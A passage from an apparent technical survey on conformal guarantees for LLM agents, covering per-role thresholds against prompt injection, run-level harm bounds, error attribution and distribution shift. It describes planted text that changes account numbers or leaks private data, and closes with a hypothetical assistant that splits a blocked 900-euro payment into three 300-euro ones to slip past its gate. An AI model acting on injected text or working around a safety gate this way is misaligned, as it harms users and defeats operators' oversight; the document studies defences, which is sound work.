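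A simple case contradicts this theorem. Let 20% of answers be wrong regardless of their score, and set α = 0.10. Then 20% of accepted answers are wrong at any threshold. The rule still accepts some answers whenever the ten least doubtful calibration answers are all right, which happens with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A similar example exists for any rule that sometimes accepts an answer, because a useless score can look good on the calibration set by chance. No such rule can therefore guarantee an exact bound on the conditional rate for every distribution.

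In practice, the rule's error rate can still be close to its target if the scores are informative and the calibration set is large. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests with a 5% target, the error rate among accepted answers averaged 4.97% over 500 random splits. In another test with the same target, the rule accepted 71.9% of a model's correct answers, while a rule based on exact confidence limits accepted 62.4%.

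Such limits are more cautious because, as in Learn Then Test, they hold for the particular calibration set used. They don't require a monotone loss, but only executed cases count towards the sample. To certify a conditional rate of 1% with 95% confidence, the firm needs at least 299 executed calibration cases, all harmless. If the gate executes a fifth of proposals, the firm must label about 1,500 proposals to get that many. With conformal risk control, 99 labelled proposals can be enough to bound the joint rate at 1%.

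*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* keeps the guarantee on average over calibration sets but adds an allowance for instability. The allowance for the rearranged loss is

2 · max(α, 1−α) · E[K] / (n+1)

where K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking when one case is removed. With n = 1,000, α = 0.05 and an average K of 3, this is about 0.6 percentage points. The preprint adds this figure directly to the error rate among accepted cases, but it should first be divided by the share accepted. If the gate accepts a fifth of cases, the allowance grows to about 2.8 points and the bound to 7.8%.

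### A low average with an unsafe account number

An average over the fields of a tool call can hide harm too, because text planted in an email or web page may change only the account number. *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, the July 2026 preprint that sets a separate threshold for each role a field can have, distinguishes roles such as target (a recipient or account), credential, command and content. A field counts as violated if untrusted text changed its value against the user's intent. The rate of interest for a role r is

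V(r) = P(violated and allowed, given role r)

Suppose the gate limits violated and allowed fields to a share α of all fields, and let p be the share of fields with role r. The violations in role r cannot outnumber all violations together, so p · V(r) ≤ α, or

V(r) ≤ α / p

This bound is tight, because all the violations may occur in fields with the same role. In the preprint's data, about 12% of fields were targets, which determine where something goes. Under an overall limit of 1%, 100 out of 10,000 fields may be violated and allowed, and all 100 may be among the 1,200 targets, a rate of roughly 8%.

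A gate that uses only the overall loss cannot distinguish violations in account numbers from violations in reference texts. Guaranteeing 1% for targets therefore requires lowering the overall limit to α · p, or 0.12%. This doesn't take many more labels: certifying 0.12% requires at least 833 fields, which would contain about 100 targets, and a separate 1% limit for targets requires 99 targets. However, the stricter threshold also applies to content fields, where untrusted text is often legitimate, such as when an agent copies from an email to forward its main points.

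When each role has its own threshold, the gate applies CORA's rule to each role separately, using only that role's limit and its n_r labelled fields. For example, with 299 labelled target fields and a limit of 1%, at most two violated fields may pass. If a new field scores above its role's threshold, the gate restores a trusted value if it has one, and otherwise abstains or escalates.

Credentials were too rare to certify separately. Depending on the model and the split of the data, the calibration set contained between 0 and 22 credentials, fewer than the 99 needed for a 1% limit. The researchers therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands and certified the pool. The pooled limit is again an average, so if credentials made up 5% of the pool, a 1% limit would allow violations in up to 20% of them. None of the credentials in the experiments had an allowed violation, but the pooled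 certificate does not guarantee that result.

### What separate thresholds achieved and cost

The researchers tested the method on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two benchmarks in which planted text is meant to misdirect an agent that uses tools. They recorded runs of six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and applied each defence to the recordings without running the models again. Each field's score was its similarity to the untrusted text minus its similarity to the user's request.

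On InjecAgent, a single conformal threshold with an overall limit of 10% kept violations to 2.9% of all fields, but it let through every attacked target field. Separate thresholds let none through. The next table gives averages, in per cent, over the six models on AgentDojo. The first three defences are simplified imitations of existing systems (CaMeL, FIDES and PACT), so their results do not measure those systems.

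| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed if flagged calls are rejected | Tasks completed if flagged fields are restored | Harmless fields changed or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 35.1 | 35.1 | 0.0 |
| Blocking whole calls | 1.0 | 22.0 | 27.2 | 44.8 |
| Labels for untrusted data | 2.1 | 22.2 | 27.5 | 30.4 |
| Fixed threshold per argument | 2.1 | 27.2 | 32.3 | 6.6 |
| One conformal threshold | 6.0 | 27.4 | 35.0 | 16.4 |
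| Conformal threshold per role | 0.0 | 9.9 | 25.2 | 30.6 |

Separate conformal thresholds stopped every attack in this comparison, but when the gate rejected flagged calls, the agents completed only 9.9% of tasks, less than a third of what they completed undefended. Restoring trusted values instead raised this to 25.2%. The fixed threshold let 2.1% of attacks succeed but interfered with far fewer harmless fields, so an operator might reasonably prefer it for low-value work.

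The gate was stricter than its target required, which explains part of the downside. With a limit of 2% on target fields, the violation rate was 0% for five of the six models and 0.2% for the other. Conformal risk control chooses the loosest threshold that meets the limit, so rates should be closer to 2% where violations are common without the gate. A likely explanation is that many fields have the same score, so the next looser threshold would let too many violations through at once.

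Weighting dangerous fields more heavily within a single threshold did not solve the problem. In a comparison with a violation limit of 1% on target fields, these variants either allowed violations in up to 21.2% of those fields or reduced task completion to as little as 0.4% for one model. Separate thresholds kept violations at 0.3% or less and task completion between 9.4% and 14.9%. The comparison used a diagnostic score based on the attacker's intended value, which a real gate could not access.

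The researchers also applied the frozen thresholds to eight new combinations of models and attacks, counting a combination as compliant if the violation rate in target fields was at most 2%. Separate thresholds for each role complied every time, with or without the conformal correction, while a single conformal threshold complied 57.5% of the time, so the robustness came from separating the roles. When the researchers recomputed the thresholds on labelled cases from the new conditions, the correction raised compliance from 89.4% to 97.5%. The recomputed conformal thresholds complied slightly less often than the frozen ones, but only they carry a guarantee for the new conditions. That guarantee applies to the average violation rate, so an occasional rate above 2% does not contradict it.

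Violation rates also stayed within the bound for all 24 combinations of model and tool set when the researchers calibrated thresholds on three of AgentDojo's four sets of tools, froze them, and tested on the fourth. The highest rate was 1.5%, but the gate changed or blocked 42.2% of harmless fields.

In stress tests, attackers adapted to the defence or used methods absent from calibration. A fixed threshold exceeded its limit in several tests. Separate conformal thresholds stayed within theirs, with recalibration in the hardest case. In that case the score had become nearly useless, and the gate met the limit only by interfering with 84% of harmless fields. Wrong role labels also weakened the defence. When 30% were wrong, violations in target fields rose to 4.5%.

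The replays cannot show how an agent would respond to a blocked call. It might find another way to finish the task, or repeat the call until the user gives up, so real task completion could be higher or lower than in the table. Fields from the same episode can also be correlated. If one email with three recipients supplies three calibration fields, n_r overstates the amount of independent evidence, and the exact confidence limits that the preprint also offers can be too optimistic. Using one randomly chosen field per role from each episode avoids this but leaves fewer cases.

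The guarantee covers only the values of individual fields. It does not cover whether the agent chose the right tool, left out a necessary action, made its calls in the wrong order or leaked information through a low-risk field. The violation rate per call can also exceed the rate per field. If each call has three high-risk fields with a limit of 1% each, up to 3% of calls may contain a violation, and the rate for a whole run can be even higher.

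### Rates that fall when attacks are rare

V(r) counts attacked and unattacked fields alike. An unattacked field can't have a violation caused by an attack, so the rate is a product:

V(r) = π · V_att(r)

Here π is the share of role-r fields that are attacked, and V_att(r) is the share of those fields that the gate lets through in violated form. Suppose a gate fails on half of all attacked account fields. If attackers target 2% of account fields, V is 1%. If they target only 0.2%, V drops to 0.1%, although the gate is as weak as before. If they target 40%, V rises to 20%.

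Feng and colleagues' results show this effect. When they combined their harmful phone tasks with an equal weight of harmless ones, CORA's joint harm rate fell from 4.37% to 2.19%, and the ungated AutoGLM agent's fell from 3.58% to 1.79%. Both rates halved because the harmless tasks contributed no harm, not because either system had become safer. CORA's conditional rate also fell, from 5.34% to 2.44%. Two systems' harm rates are therefore comparable only if harmful cases make up the same share of each system's tasks.

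In the preprint on field roles, by contrast, attackers targeted between 85% and 94% of the target fields, so V and V_att were nearly equal. In a firm where attacks are rare, a gate would meet a 1% limit on V much more easily, and any gate would meet it if attackers targeted fewer than 1% of account fields.

An operator can remove this dependence by calibrating only on attacked fields. This bounds V_att, a kind of miss rate that does not change with the number of attacks. The operator doesn't need to know which new fields are under attack, because the gate applies the same threshold to all of them. But the calibration set must contain enough attacked fields. With 40, the lowest certifiable level is 1/41, or 2.4%. The past attacks must also be exchangeable with future ones, which is doubtful when an attacker can study the gate and change methods.

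### Guarantees for a single case

The rates so far describe collections of actions, but the person whose payment is due today would prefer a guarantee for that payment. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients. Those predictions might be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for everyone else.

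A guarantee for each case would require coverage of at least 1−α given the new case's exact features x, for almost every x and every possible distribution. No useful method can provide this when features vary continuously, a result that *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) traces to a 2005 book by Vovk and colleagues. For a numerical prediction, any method with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every x.

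This is because a finite sample almost never contains another case with exactly the same features. The data therefore cannot rule out a different right answer in a tiny region around x, and a method that must work for every distribution has to allow for this. By the same argument, each of five candidate actions must stay in the set with probability at least 1−α. At α = 0.15, the average set would contain at least 4.25 of the five, as it did when random numbers replaced the payment assistant's scores.

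Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, with coverage of 1−α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of cases, however the group is drawn. Running ordinary conformal prediction at level αδ is a crude way to achieve this. Errors in the group are part of all errors, so δ times the group's error rate is at most αδ, and the group's error rate is at most α. The same calculation applies to a rare field role. With α = 0.05 and groups of at least 10%, the level is 0.005, so the sets need 99.5% coverage instead of 95%.

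The paper's main result is that, for continuous features, any method that meets the guarantee for all such groups must produce intervals about as long, on average, as those from the crude approach or a randomised version of it. An operator who wants protection for every possible group that makes up 1% of cases has to calibrate at α/100.

If the operator defines the groups beforehand, Mondrian conformal prediction can guarantee coverage for each group. It computes a separate threshold in each one, so the rank argument applies within each group and coverage there is at least 1−α. The payment assistant could have one threshold for regular suppliers and another for new ones. Separate thresholds for field roles apply the same idea to losses.

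Each group then needs its own labels. If the firm splits its 400 calibration cases into eight groups of 50, the true coverage in a group has a standard deviation of about 4.8 percentage points at α = 0.15, compared with 1.8 points for a single threshold set from all 400 cases. The lowest certifiable error level also rises, from 1/401 to 1/51.

Groups can overlap, since a payment may go to a new supplier and also be in a foreign currency. Barber and colleagues therefore compute a threshold for each sufficiently large group and use the most cautious threshold from the groups that contain the new case. This remains useful only if the collection of groups is simple compared with the number of calibration cases. If the collection is rich enough to separate the cases in almost any way, the impossibility result applies again.

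*Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) applies this approach to filtering claims in generated text. The filter's threshold varies with features of the prompt, such as its topic, so that the guarantee can hold within chosen groups and not only on average. A fixed target for the probability of correctness can force the filter to delete most of an answer on a difficult topic. The method can instead state a lower probability for that answer and keep more of its claims.

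## Guarantees that cover a whole run of many steps

The bounds so far apply to one decision at a time, but an agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that a 50-step run contains no errors is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. For 99% of such runs to be error-free, each step would have to be right about 99.98% of the time.

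Errors within a run are rarely independent, because each step builds on the agent's earlier outputs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that surveys the field, gives this as the reason that good calibration at each step provides limited information about the whole run. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, states 90% confidence at each, and is right at each step in 90% of runs, so it is perfectly calibrated at every step. The share of runs without errors still depends on how the errors are distributed. If they are independent, it is 35%. At the extremes, it is 90% if the agent misreads the task in one run out of ten and gets every step of that run wrong, and 0% if every run contains exactly one wrong step, at a random position.

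Lin and colleagues also measured calibration on real runs of four models, both at checkpoints during each run and at the end. The runs had up to 50 steps. Step errors were indeed correlated. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all checkpoints hid overconfidence late in the runs.

### Bounding a run from its steps

The probability of at least one error in a run is at most the sum of the error probabilities of its steps, however the errors are related (the union bound). With a 1% error probability per step, up to half of 50-step runs may contain an error, so the 60% error-free rate from the independent case is not guaranteed. To guarantee errors in at most 1% of runs, the operator must hold each step to 0.02% (1%/50). Because of the 1/(n+1) floor, this takes at least 4,999 labelled cases instead of 99.

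The union bound is wasteful when errors tend to fall in the same runs. For two steps, the exact failure rate is

P(run fails) = p₁ + p₂ − q₁₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates of the steps and q₁₂ is the share of runs in which both fail. If each step fails in 5% of runs, the union bound gives 10% and independence gives 9.75%. With a correlation of 0.3 between the errors, q₁₂ is about 1.7% and the failure rate is 8.3%.

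In the preprint *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) asks how much of this difference an operator can prove. The security system's stages may come from different vendors, so nobody can recalibrate them together. The operator can still audit the system by labelling a sample of cases, counting how often the stages fail together, and subtracting a lower confidence limit for that overlap from the union bound.

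With three or more steps, a valid bound on the chance that at least one step fails starts with the sum of the steps' failure rates and subtracts only enough pairwise overlaps to link all the steps without a loop. For three steps, that means two pairs. Subtracting the overlap of every pair can understate the risk. Li constructs a case in which each of three steps fails half the time and each pair fails together in 27% of runs. Subtracting all three overlaps gives 150% − 81% = 69%, but the true rate of at least one failure can be 73% or 96%, depending on how often all three steps fail at once. Data about pairs cannot distinguish the two. Subtracting two overlaps gives a valid bound of 150% − 54% = 96%.

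In Li's two-stage experiments, a language model first assigned network traffic to one of five categories, such as normal or denial of service, and then identified which of four variants of an attack it was. Li tested each of six open models on two datasets. The target error rate was 10% for the whole run and 5% for each stage. On average, the prediction sets missed the true label at one or both stages in 7.3% of cases.

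Proving a rate below 10% took many labels. With audits of 397 cases on one dataset and 109 on the other, the certified upper limit averaged 12.4%, worse than the union bound, which needs no audit. With 3,500 and 1,376 cases, the limit averaged 8.6%, but only seven of the 12 combinations were below 10%. These limits came from counting failures of the whole chain directly. When Li used only separate limits for each stage and their overlap, the average was 9.9%, so almost all of the gain disappeared. So many labels are needed partly because joint failures are rare. If both stages fail together in one case out of 1,000, the operator needs about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing a joint failure at least once.

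The correlation was about zero on one dataset and between 0.15 and 0.78 on the other. Using a different model for each stage barely changed it, but shuffling the cases between stages removed it. The errors therefore coincided because some inputs were hard for every model, so an operator can't expect two models from different developers to fail independently. An earlier version of the experiment found an average correlation of 0.78 instead of 0.30 because the second label merely renamed the first.

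The experiment tests a fixed pipeline in which both stages receive the same network traffic and the first stage's decisions do not change it. An agent's first action, however, can change everything it encounters afterwards.

### One score for the whole run

An operator who can calibrate all the steps together can use a more direct solution, which is to treat a whole run as a single case. Ren and colleagues did this to extend KnowNo, their method for robots that ask for help, and CROP does the same with a reasoning trace. Only the runs, not the steps within them, have to be independent draws from one distribution.

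Each calibration run consists of a scenario, the contexts the robot meets at steps 1 to T, and the right action at each step. Let p_t(a) be the model's probability for action a at step t. The score of a run is that of its worst step:

S = max over t of [1 − p_t(right action at step t)]

If the right actions in a three-step run had probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the run's score would be 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The n run scores give the threshold q exactly as for single decisions. The prediction set for a new run contains every sequence of actions whose worst step scores no higher than q. This set contains the right sequence with probability at least 1−α, by the rank argument.

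In this form the set is useless to a robot, which would need the contexts of all future steps before choosing its first action. But a maximum is at most q exactly when every term is at most q. A sequence therefore belongs to the set if and only if each of its actions passes the threshold at its own step, so the set is a product:

C = C₁ × C₂ × … × C_T

Here C_t contains the actions with 1 − p_t(a) ≤ q. The robot can compute C₁ from the first context alone, act, observe the result, compute C₂, and so on, using the same threshold q each time. If the sets at three steps contain one, two and one of the five options, the robot has kept two of the 125 possible sequences without listing any of them.

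Most other ways of scoring a run lack this property. If the score were the product of the probabilities, for example, whether a doubtful first action passed would depend on how certain the model was at steps two and three, which the robot has not reached. The search robots in *Explore until Confident* also use the worst score of a run.

A guarantee for the whole run requires a stricter threshold at each step. If the steps were independent and equally difficult, a run-level target of 85% over 50 steps would require the right action to pass at each step with probability 0.85^(1/50), or about 99.7%. The threshold can be less strict when errors cluster in a few difficult runs, and calibration on whole runs accounts for this without estimating how errors are correlated across steps.

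### Why feedback does not break the guarantee, and what does

The robot's actions determine which contexts it meets next, so a deployed run may not resemble the calibration runs. Ren and colleagues address this by building the calibration set from contexts that result from taking the right actions at every earlier step.

We can compare the robot's real run in a new scenario with an imaginary run in which it takes the right action at every step. The imaginary run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs, so with probability at least 1−α every right action in it passes the threshold. When that happens, the first set in the real run contains the right action, because both runs begin in the same context. The robot takes that action if it is the only option, and otherwise asks a person, who picks it if they answer truthfully. Either way, the second context is also the same in both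 runs, and the argument repeats until the task is finished. The robot can therefore take a wrong action only if a right action is missing from one of the sets, which happens with probability at most α.

The proof covers only the first departure from that path. Suppose the payment assistant from earlier sections has to update a supplier's details over ten steps, and at step two only the wrong supplier's file passes the threshold, so the assistant opens it without asking. Every later step may then look certain because it fits the open file. No calibration run contained such a situation, so the threshold gives no assurance that the assistant will ask at step three. Under the bound, this is one failed run whether the assistant stops at once or overwrites eight more fields. A run also counts as failed if the assistant notices the mistake and undoes it, so for tasks that allow recovery the true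 success rate can be higher than the guarantee.

Human mistakes can also make a run fail, and there are more chances for them in a long run. If the robot asks m questions per run on average and the person answers a share e of them wrongly, the failure rate can be as high as α + m·e.

The guarantee may not cover a run even if the person answers truthfully. When a robot has to pick up three blocks in any order, there are six correct sequences. Calibration follows only one of them, taking at each step the acceptable action that the model ranks as most probable. For the deployed run to follow the same rule, the person must also choose the highest-ranked acceptable action. Ren and colleagues therefore show the options in order of the model's probabilities and ask the person for the first acceptable one. A person who prefers to start with a lower-ranked block makes no error, but the proof does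 not cover the resulting sequence.

### Sorting toy food in 2023

Ren and colleagues tested the multi-step method on a robot arm that had to sort three pieces of toy food according to a simulated person's preferences. The person liked healthy food such as eggs and fruit and disliked things like doughnuts, but the prompt revealed only some of these preferences. The language model was again PaLM 2-L, the target was 75%, and each method was run for 50 trials. The comparison methods were the same as in the kitchen experiment.

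| Method | Plan success | Task success | Average set size | Steps with a question | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.72 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Uncalibrated set | 0.76 | 0.72 | 2.04 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Never asks | 0.41 | 0.38 | – | 0 | 0 |

KnowNo's plans succeeded in 76% of trials, close to the target, though with 50 trials chance typically shifts the percentage by about six points. Task success was slightly lower, at 74%, because the guarantee covers the plan but not the arm's movements. Without help, the plan was right in 41% of trials. If each trial had three steps, one per item, and errors were independent, the model would have chosen the right action about three times in four at each step.

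The chance that the robot asks for help at least once also grows with the number of steps. The robot asked in 58% of steps but in 92% of trials, which is about what three independent steps would give (1 − 0.42³ ≈ 93%). A person could therefore leave the robot alone for the whole trial in only one trial out of 12. Three steps per trial would also mean about 1.7 questions per trial. If the person answered 5% of them wrongly, the guaranteed success rate would drop from 75% to about 66%.

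### Harm that no single step contains

KnowNo needs a right action at every step. For many agents, harm is easier to recognise than the right action, but it can arise from steps that each look harmless. For example, an agent might read a private certificate as part of its job, copy a field from it into a note, and later email the note to someone outside the organisation. The email looks ordinary unless one knows where the note's contents came from.

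*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026, preprint) applies conformal risk control to whole runs to deal with such cases. The operator first records runs without a gate. A scorer then gives each proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1, based on the action and selected earlier records, and the gate ends the run before the first action that scores above a threshold λ. A fixed list of rules, called the "ledger", determines whether the steps executed up to that point include a harmful event such as a leak. The loss L(λ) is 1 if they do and 0 otherwise. Raising λ never shortens the executed part, and harm that has occurred stays in the ledger, so the loss is monotone in λ. The operator then picks the largest λ that passes the same test as in the phone gate CORA, with complete runs in place of single steps. If runs are exchangeable, a new run causes harm listed in the ledger with probability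 at most α.

Measuring harm per run rather than per step matters because one harmful step is a small fraction of a long run. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps per run and leaks data at the last step in 30% of runs. At most 2% of the steps in any run are harmful, so an operator who tolerates that rate would let every run finish, including the 30% that end in a leak.

Yu and colleagues found the same effect on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, with 984 recorded runs for each of two models. Without a gate, 13.3% of Qwen2.5-14B's runs and 22.5% of Qwen3-14B's caused harm. They calibrated one gate to keep the share of harmful steps below 5%. With Qwen2.5, it met that target at 2.7%, but 13.3% of runs still caused harm, the same share as without a gate. Gates calibrated on whole runs kept the average share of harmful runs within their limits. However, the step-based gate also used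 only the current proposal and not the history, so the calibration method may not explain the whole difference.

The amount of harmless work the gate stops depends on the scorer's inputs. If a harmful email and a harmless one receive identical scores throughout their runs, the gate must send both with the same probability. Let p be the share of runs with the harmful email and α the limit on the share of all runs in which it is sent. The probability of sending either email can then be at most α/p. With p = 10% and α = 1%, the gate has to block at least 90% of these harmless emails.

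G-CARB therefore gives the scorer only the records on a path from a private source to the proposed action, which it traces through shared identifiers and copied text. On AgentDojo with Qwen2.5 and a limit of 5%, this raised the share of tasks the agent completed alone by about ten percentage points compared with scoring the full history. But choosing the same number of earlier records at random worked equally well, with 16.8% of tasks completed, compared with 43.6% without a gate. The scorer adds risk for every private record it receives, even unrelated ones, so leaving records out helped regardless of which ones were removed. Tracing the path was clearly better only in runs that the researchers constructed to test it. In one set of these runs, G-CARB stopped every leak and no harmless runs. The gate stopped a third of the harmless runs when the scorer received the full history, and two thirds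 when it received random records.

The ledger limits the guarantee in a similar way. Its rules detect exact markers and matching tool calls, so a paraphrased leak may not count as harm. Yu and colleagues also did not check the rules against human judgments.

To deal with the problem of feedback, KnowNo keeps the deployed run on the path of right actions, while G-CARB uses a gate that does nothing until it ends the run. Until then, the agent behaves exactly as it would have without a gate, so the recorded runs remain a valid guide. A gate that warns the agent, edits its prompt or lets it try again, as CORA's Diagnostician does, changes the steps that follow, and the operator would then need runs recorded with those interventions. The bound also doesn't cover what happens after a person takes over.

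### Locating the error in a run that failed

Even with a run-level bound, some runs can still fail, and someone has to find where they went wrong. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026, preprint) uses conformal prediction to narrow the search. The method calibrates on failed runs in which a person has marked the decisive error, the earliest one from which the system could not recover. For a new failed run, it returns a block of consecutive steps that contains the decisive error with probability at least 1−α.

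It needs a function that rates how likely a stretch of steps is to contain the error. Suppose a language model distributes suspicion over the eight steps of a failed run (these numbers are invented) and the rating of a stretch is the sum:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

"Left filtration" removes steps from the start of the run and keeps the longest ending whose rating does not exceed the threshold. With a threshold of 0.92, it keeps steps 4 to 8, which add up to 0.90, because including step 3 would bring the sum to 0.95. "Right filtration" removes steps from the end and keeps steps 1 to 6. The two-way version keeps only the steps that both keep, 4 to 6.

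To set the threshold for left filtration, the method scores each calibration run by the rating of the stretch from the decisive error to the end. If longer stretches never have lower ratings, this score is the smallest threshold at which the error survives. For the two-way version, the score is the larger of this rating and the rating of the stretch from the start to the error. If step 4 was the decisive error in the example, the two ratings are 0.90 and 0.60, so the score is 0.90. The threshold is the usual quantile of these scores, and the rank argument gives the guarantee.

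Feng, Sui and colleagues use the result to return the system to a state before the error and let it try again. Only the start of the stretch matters for this, so left filtration is enough. The two-way version gives a person a shorter stretch to read, but it needs a threshold at least as high, so it may return the system to an earlier state than left filtration would.

The guarantee applies only to runs that have already failed. It doesn't limit how many runs fail or ensure that the second attempt succeeds. It also assumes that each failure has one decisive error, although the preprint acknowledges that small errors can accumulate into a large one. Calibration requires failed runs, which can be scarce. Nine are enough in principle at α = 0.10, but α = 0.01 requires 99, and a system that fails in 5% of its runs would need about 2,000 runs to produce that many.

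### How many runs a 1% bound needs

The floor of 1/(n+1) applies to whole runs as well as to single decisions, so a 1% bound on harmful or failed runs needs at least 99 complete runs, however many steps each has. The table compares this with the union bound. For the union bound, the operator labels one randomly chosen step from each of many runs, because several steps from the same run would not be independent.

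| Steps per run | Allowed error per step under the union bound | Runs needed, with one labelled step each | Complete runs needed with run-level calibration | Steps in those complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 999 | 99 | 990 |
| 50 | 0.02% | 4,999 | 99 | 4,950 |
| 200 | 0.005% | 19,999 | 99 | 19,800 |

If a person has to label every step, as for KnowNo, the two approaches need almost the same number of labels. Run-level calibration needs fewer runs, which matters when each one occupies a robot for ten minutes. With 50 steps per run, both approaches set their threshold at the highest of about 5,000 step scores, so if the scores were independent, the agent would ask for help roughly equally often under either. The run-level threshold tends to be lower when high scores cluster in the same runs.

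Ren and colleagues labelled 400 multi-step runs in about four hours, or 36 seconds per run. At that speed, labelling 99 of the short sorting runs would take about an hour. Labelling 99 runs of 50 steps each, at 12 seconds per step, would take more than 16 hours. Keeping a ledger takes much less work, because it only requires establishing whether and where the first harmful event occurred, which fixed rules can do automatically.

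The minimum of 99 runs is enough only if the chosen setting let no harmful run through in calibration, and even then the bound holds only on average over calibration sets. To get a guarantee that holds with 95% confidence for the calibration set actually drawn, an operator who fixes the setting in advance needs 299 independent runs if none is harmful, the same number as for single actions, or 473 if one is. An assistant that works continuously has no complete runs to count, so it needs a guarantee that covers an unending stream of decisions.

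A strict limit can be impractical even with enough calibration runs to certify it. With 492 calibration runs, Yu and colleagues could in principle have certified a limit of about 0.2%. But at a limit of 2.5%, Qwen2.5 with G-CARB's gate completed less than 1% of its tasks without handing over to a person, because the scorer could not separate harmful runs from harmless ones well enough.

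## How agents break the exchangeability assumption

Guarantees for both single actions and whole runs assume that the deployed case is exchangeable with the calibration cases. This assumption can fail under distribution shift, which is any difference between the process that produced the calibration cases and the one that produces deployed cases. Agents are especially prone to such shifts because their surroundings change, partly as a result of their own actions.

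A shift can move three quantities. For the payment assistant, they are:

- the inputs, which are the instructions, invoices and account records that reach the assistant
- the correct answers given the inputs, or which payment is right (or harmful) for the same instruction and records
- the scores given the inputs, or how doubtful the model rates a payment for the same instruction and records

The firm can monitor inputs and scores without labels, but it needs a person to check whether the right answers have changed. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) bases its method on this difference. Ai and Ren measure a change in inputs by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployed ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives some kind of invoice an 80% probability of being deployed, that kind is about four times as common in deployment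 as in calibration. Inputs alone can't show whether the right answers have changed, so Ai and Ren have to assume a limit on the size of that change.

The firm can detect a change in the scores by running the current system on the old calibration inputs. If the recorded right answers are still correct, it can also use the new scores to compute a new threshold without new labels. A gate is harder to update this way because its labels record whether the agent's proposal was harmful, and a new version of the agent may propose something else.

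### New tasks and new versions

The simplest shift is a change in the mix of tasks. If the bookkeeper labelled routine invoices in spring and many disputed ones arrive in December, the input distribution has changed, and a monitor can detect this without labels.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026, preprint) measures the effect on mathematics problems. The system withholds an answer if its score indicates too much doubt, and the cutoff was set so that it would submit wrong answers to at most 6.5% of all problems. The smaller of the two models tested made so few mistakes on the 500 calibration problems that conformal risk control let it submit every valid answer. With the same cutoff, it submitted wrong answers to 9.8% of a harder set of problems when it could write about 4,000 tokens, and to 12.8% when it could write about 8,000. Recalibration on 300 of the harder problems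 lowered these rates to 3.7% and 5.8%, but it also reduced the share of problems with a correct submitted answer, from 25.3% to 17.8% at the shorter limit and from 30.5% to 24.3% at the longer one.

An update to the model or its prompt changes the scores for the same inputs. An update to a tool can instead change which answers are right. Suppose the bank's payment tool used to save a draft for the bookkeeper and now sends the money at once. A mistaken call that was harmless in calibration is now harmful, but the instruction and the model's score are unchanged. Monitoring scores would not reveal this, but the tool's release notes might.

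Even a change of settings can break exchangeability. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested 12 combinations of quantization and temperature on eight small language models, keeping the tasks and trained models the same. Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and temperature controls how strongly the model's probabilities favour its top choice.

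Suppose that at temperature 1, a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 and the only other answer 0.8. The right answer's probability rises to 0.33 at temperature 2 and falls to 0.06 at temperature 0.5. A threshold calibrated at temperature 2 might keep every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. At temperature 0.5, the same threshold would discard the right answer.

Doula and Mühlhäuser aimed for 90% coverage on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and ran the models with strong quantization at temperature 0.5. Calibration with the same settings gave 90.2% coverage on average. With thresholds from the other 11 combinations of quantization and temperature, coverage averaged 63.9%, and with the worst threshold for each model, 50.8%. On a set of function calls for phones, which is closer to an agent's work, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target,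 but the worst threshold missed it for six of the eight models. In some other cases a mismatch raised coverage, so an operator cannot assume that a mismatch will lower it.

This kind of shift leaves traces that can be detected without labels. Doula and Mühlhäuser counted how many answers each combination's threshold would keep and used these counts to infer which settings were in use. A simpler precaution is to calibrate under every combination and use the most cautious of the 12 thresholds. This restored the target coverage in nearly all their tests, but it also made the sets larger.

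### Shifts that the agent and the wrapper cause

The payment assistant can change its own inputs. If it pays every clear invoice immediately and leaves the disputed ones open, disputed invoices make up a growing share of the open invoices it searches, even though suppliers send the same mix as before. This is feedback shift, a distribution shift caused by the actions of the agent or the wrapper. Lin and colleagues list it as an open problem for language-model agents. Conformal methods for time series deal with distributions that change over time, but Lin and colleagues know of no study that applies them to shifts an agent causes itself.

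In control engineering, *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) assumes that feedback changes only the inputs. The controller brings the system into different states, but the distribution of the prediction error in any given state stays the same. This assumption is doubtful for the payment assistant. Suppose it overwrote Meyer's account number with a wrong one last month. The instruction "pay Meyer" and the supplier record look normal today, but a payment that would have been correct before the overwrite now goes to a stranger. The correct action for the same visible input has changed, and a monitor without labels would probably miss the change.

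The wrapper also shifts the inputs. If the firm recorded its calibration runs without a gate, none of them shows how the assistant behaves after a payment is blocked. Once deployed, the assistant might respond to a blocked payment of 900 euros by trying three payments of 300. The firm can detect this shift without labels by counting blocked payments, but it cannot tell from the count how often the assistant's next proposal will be harmful.

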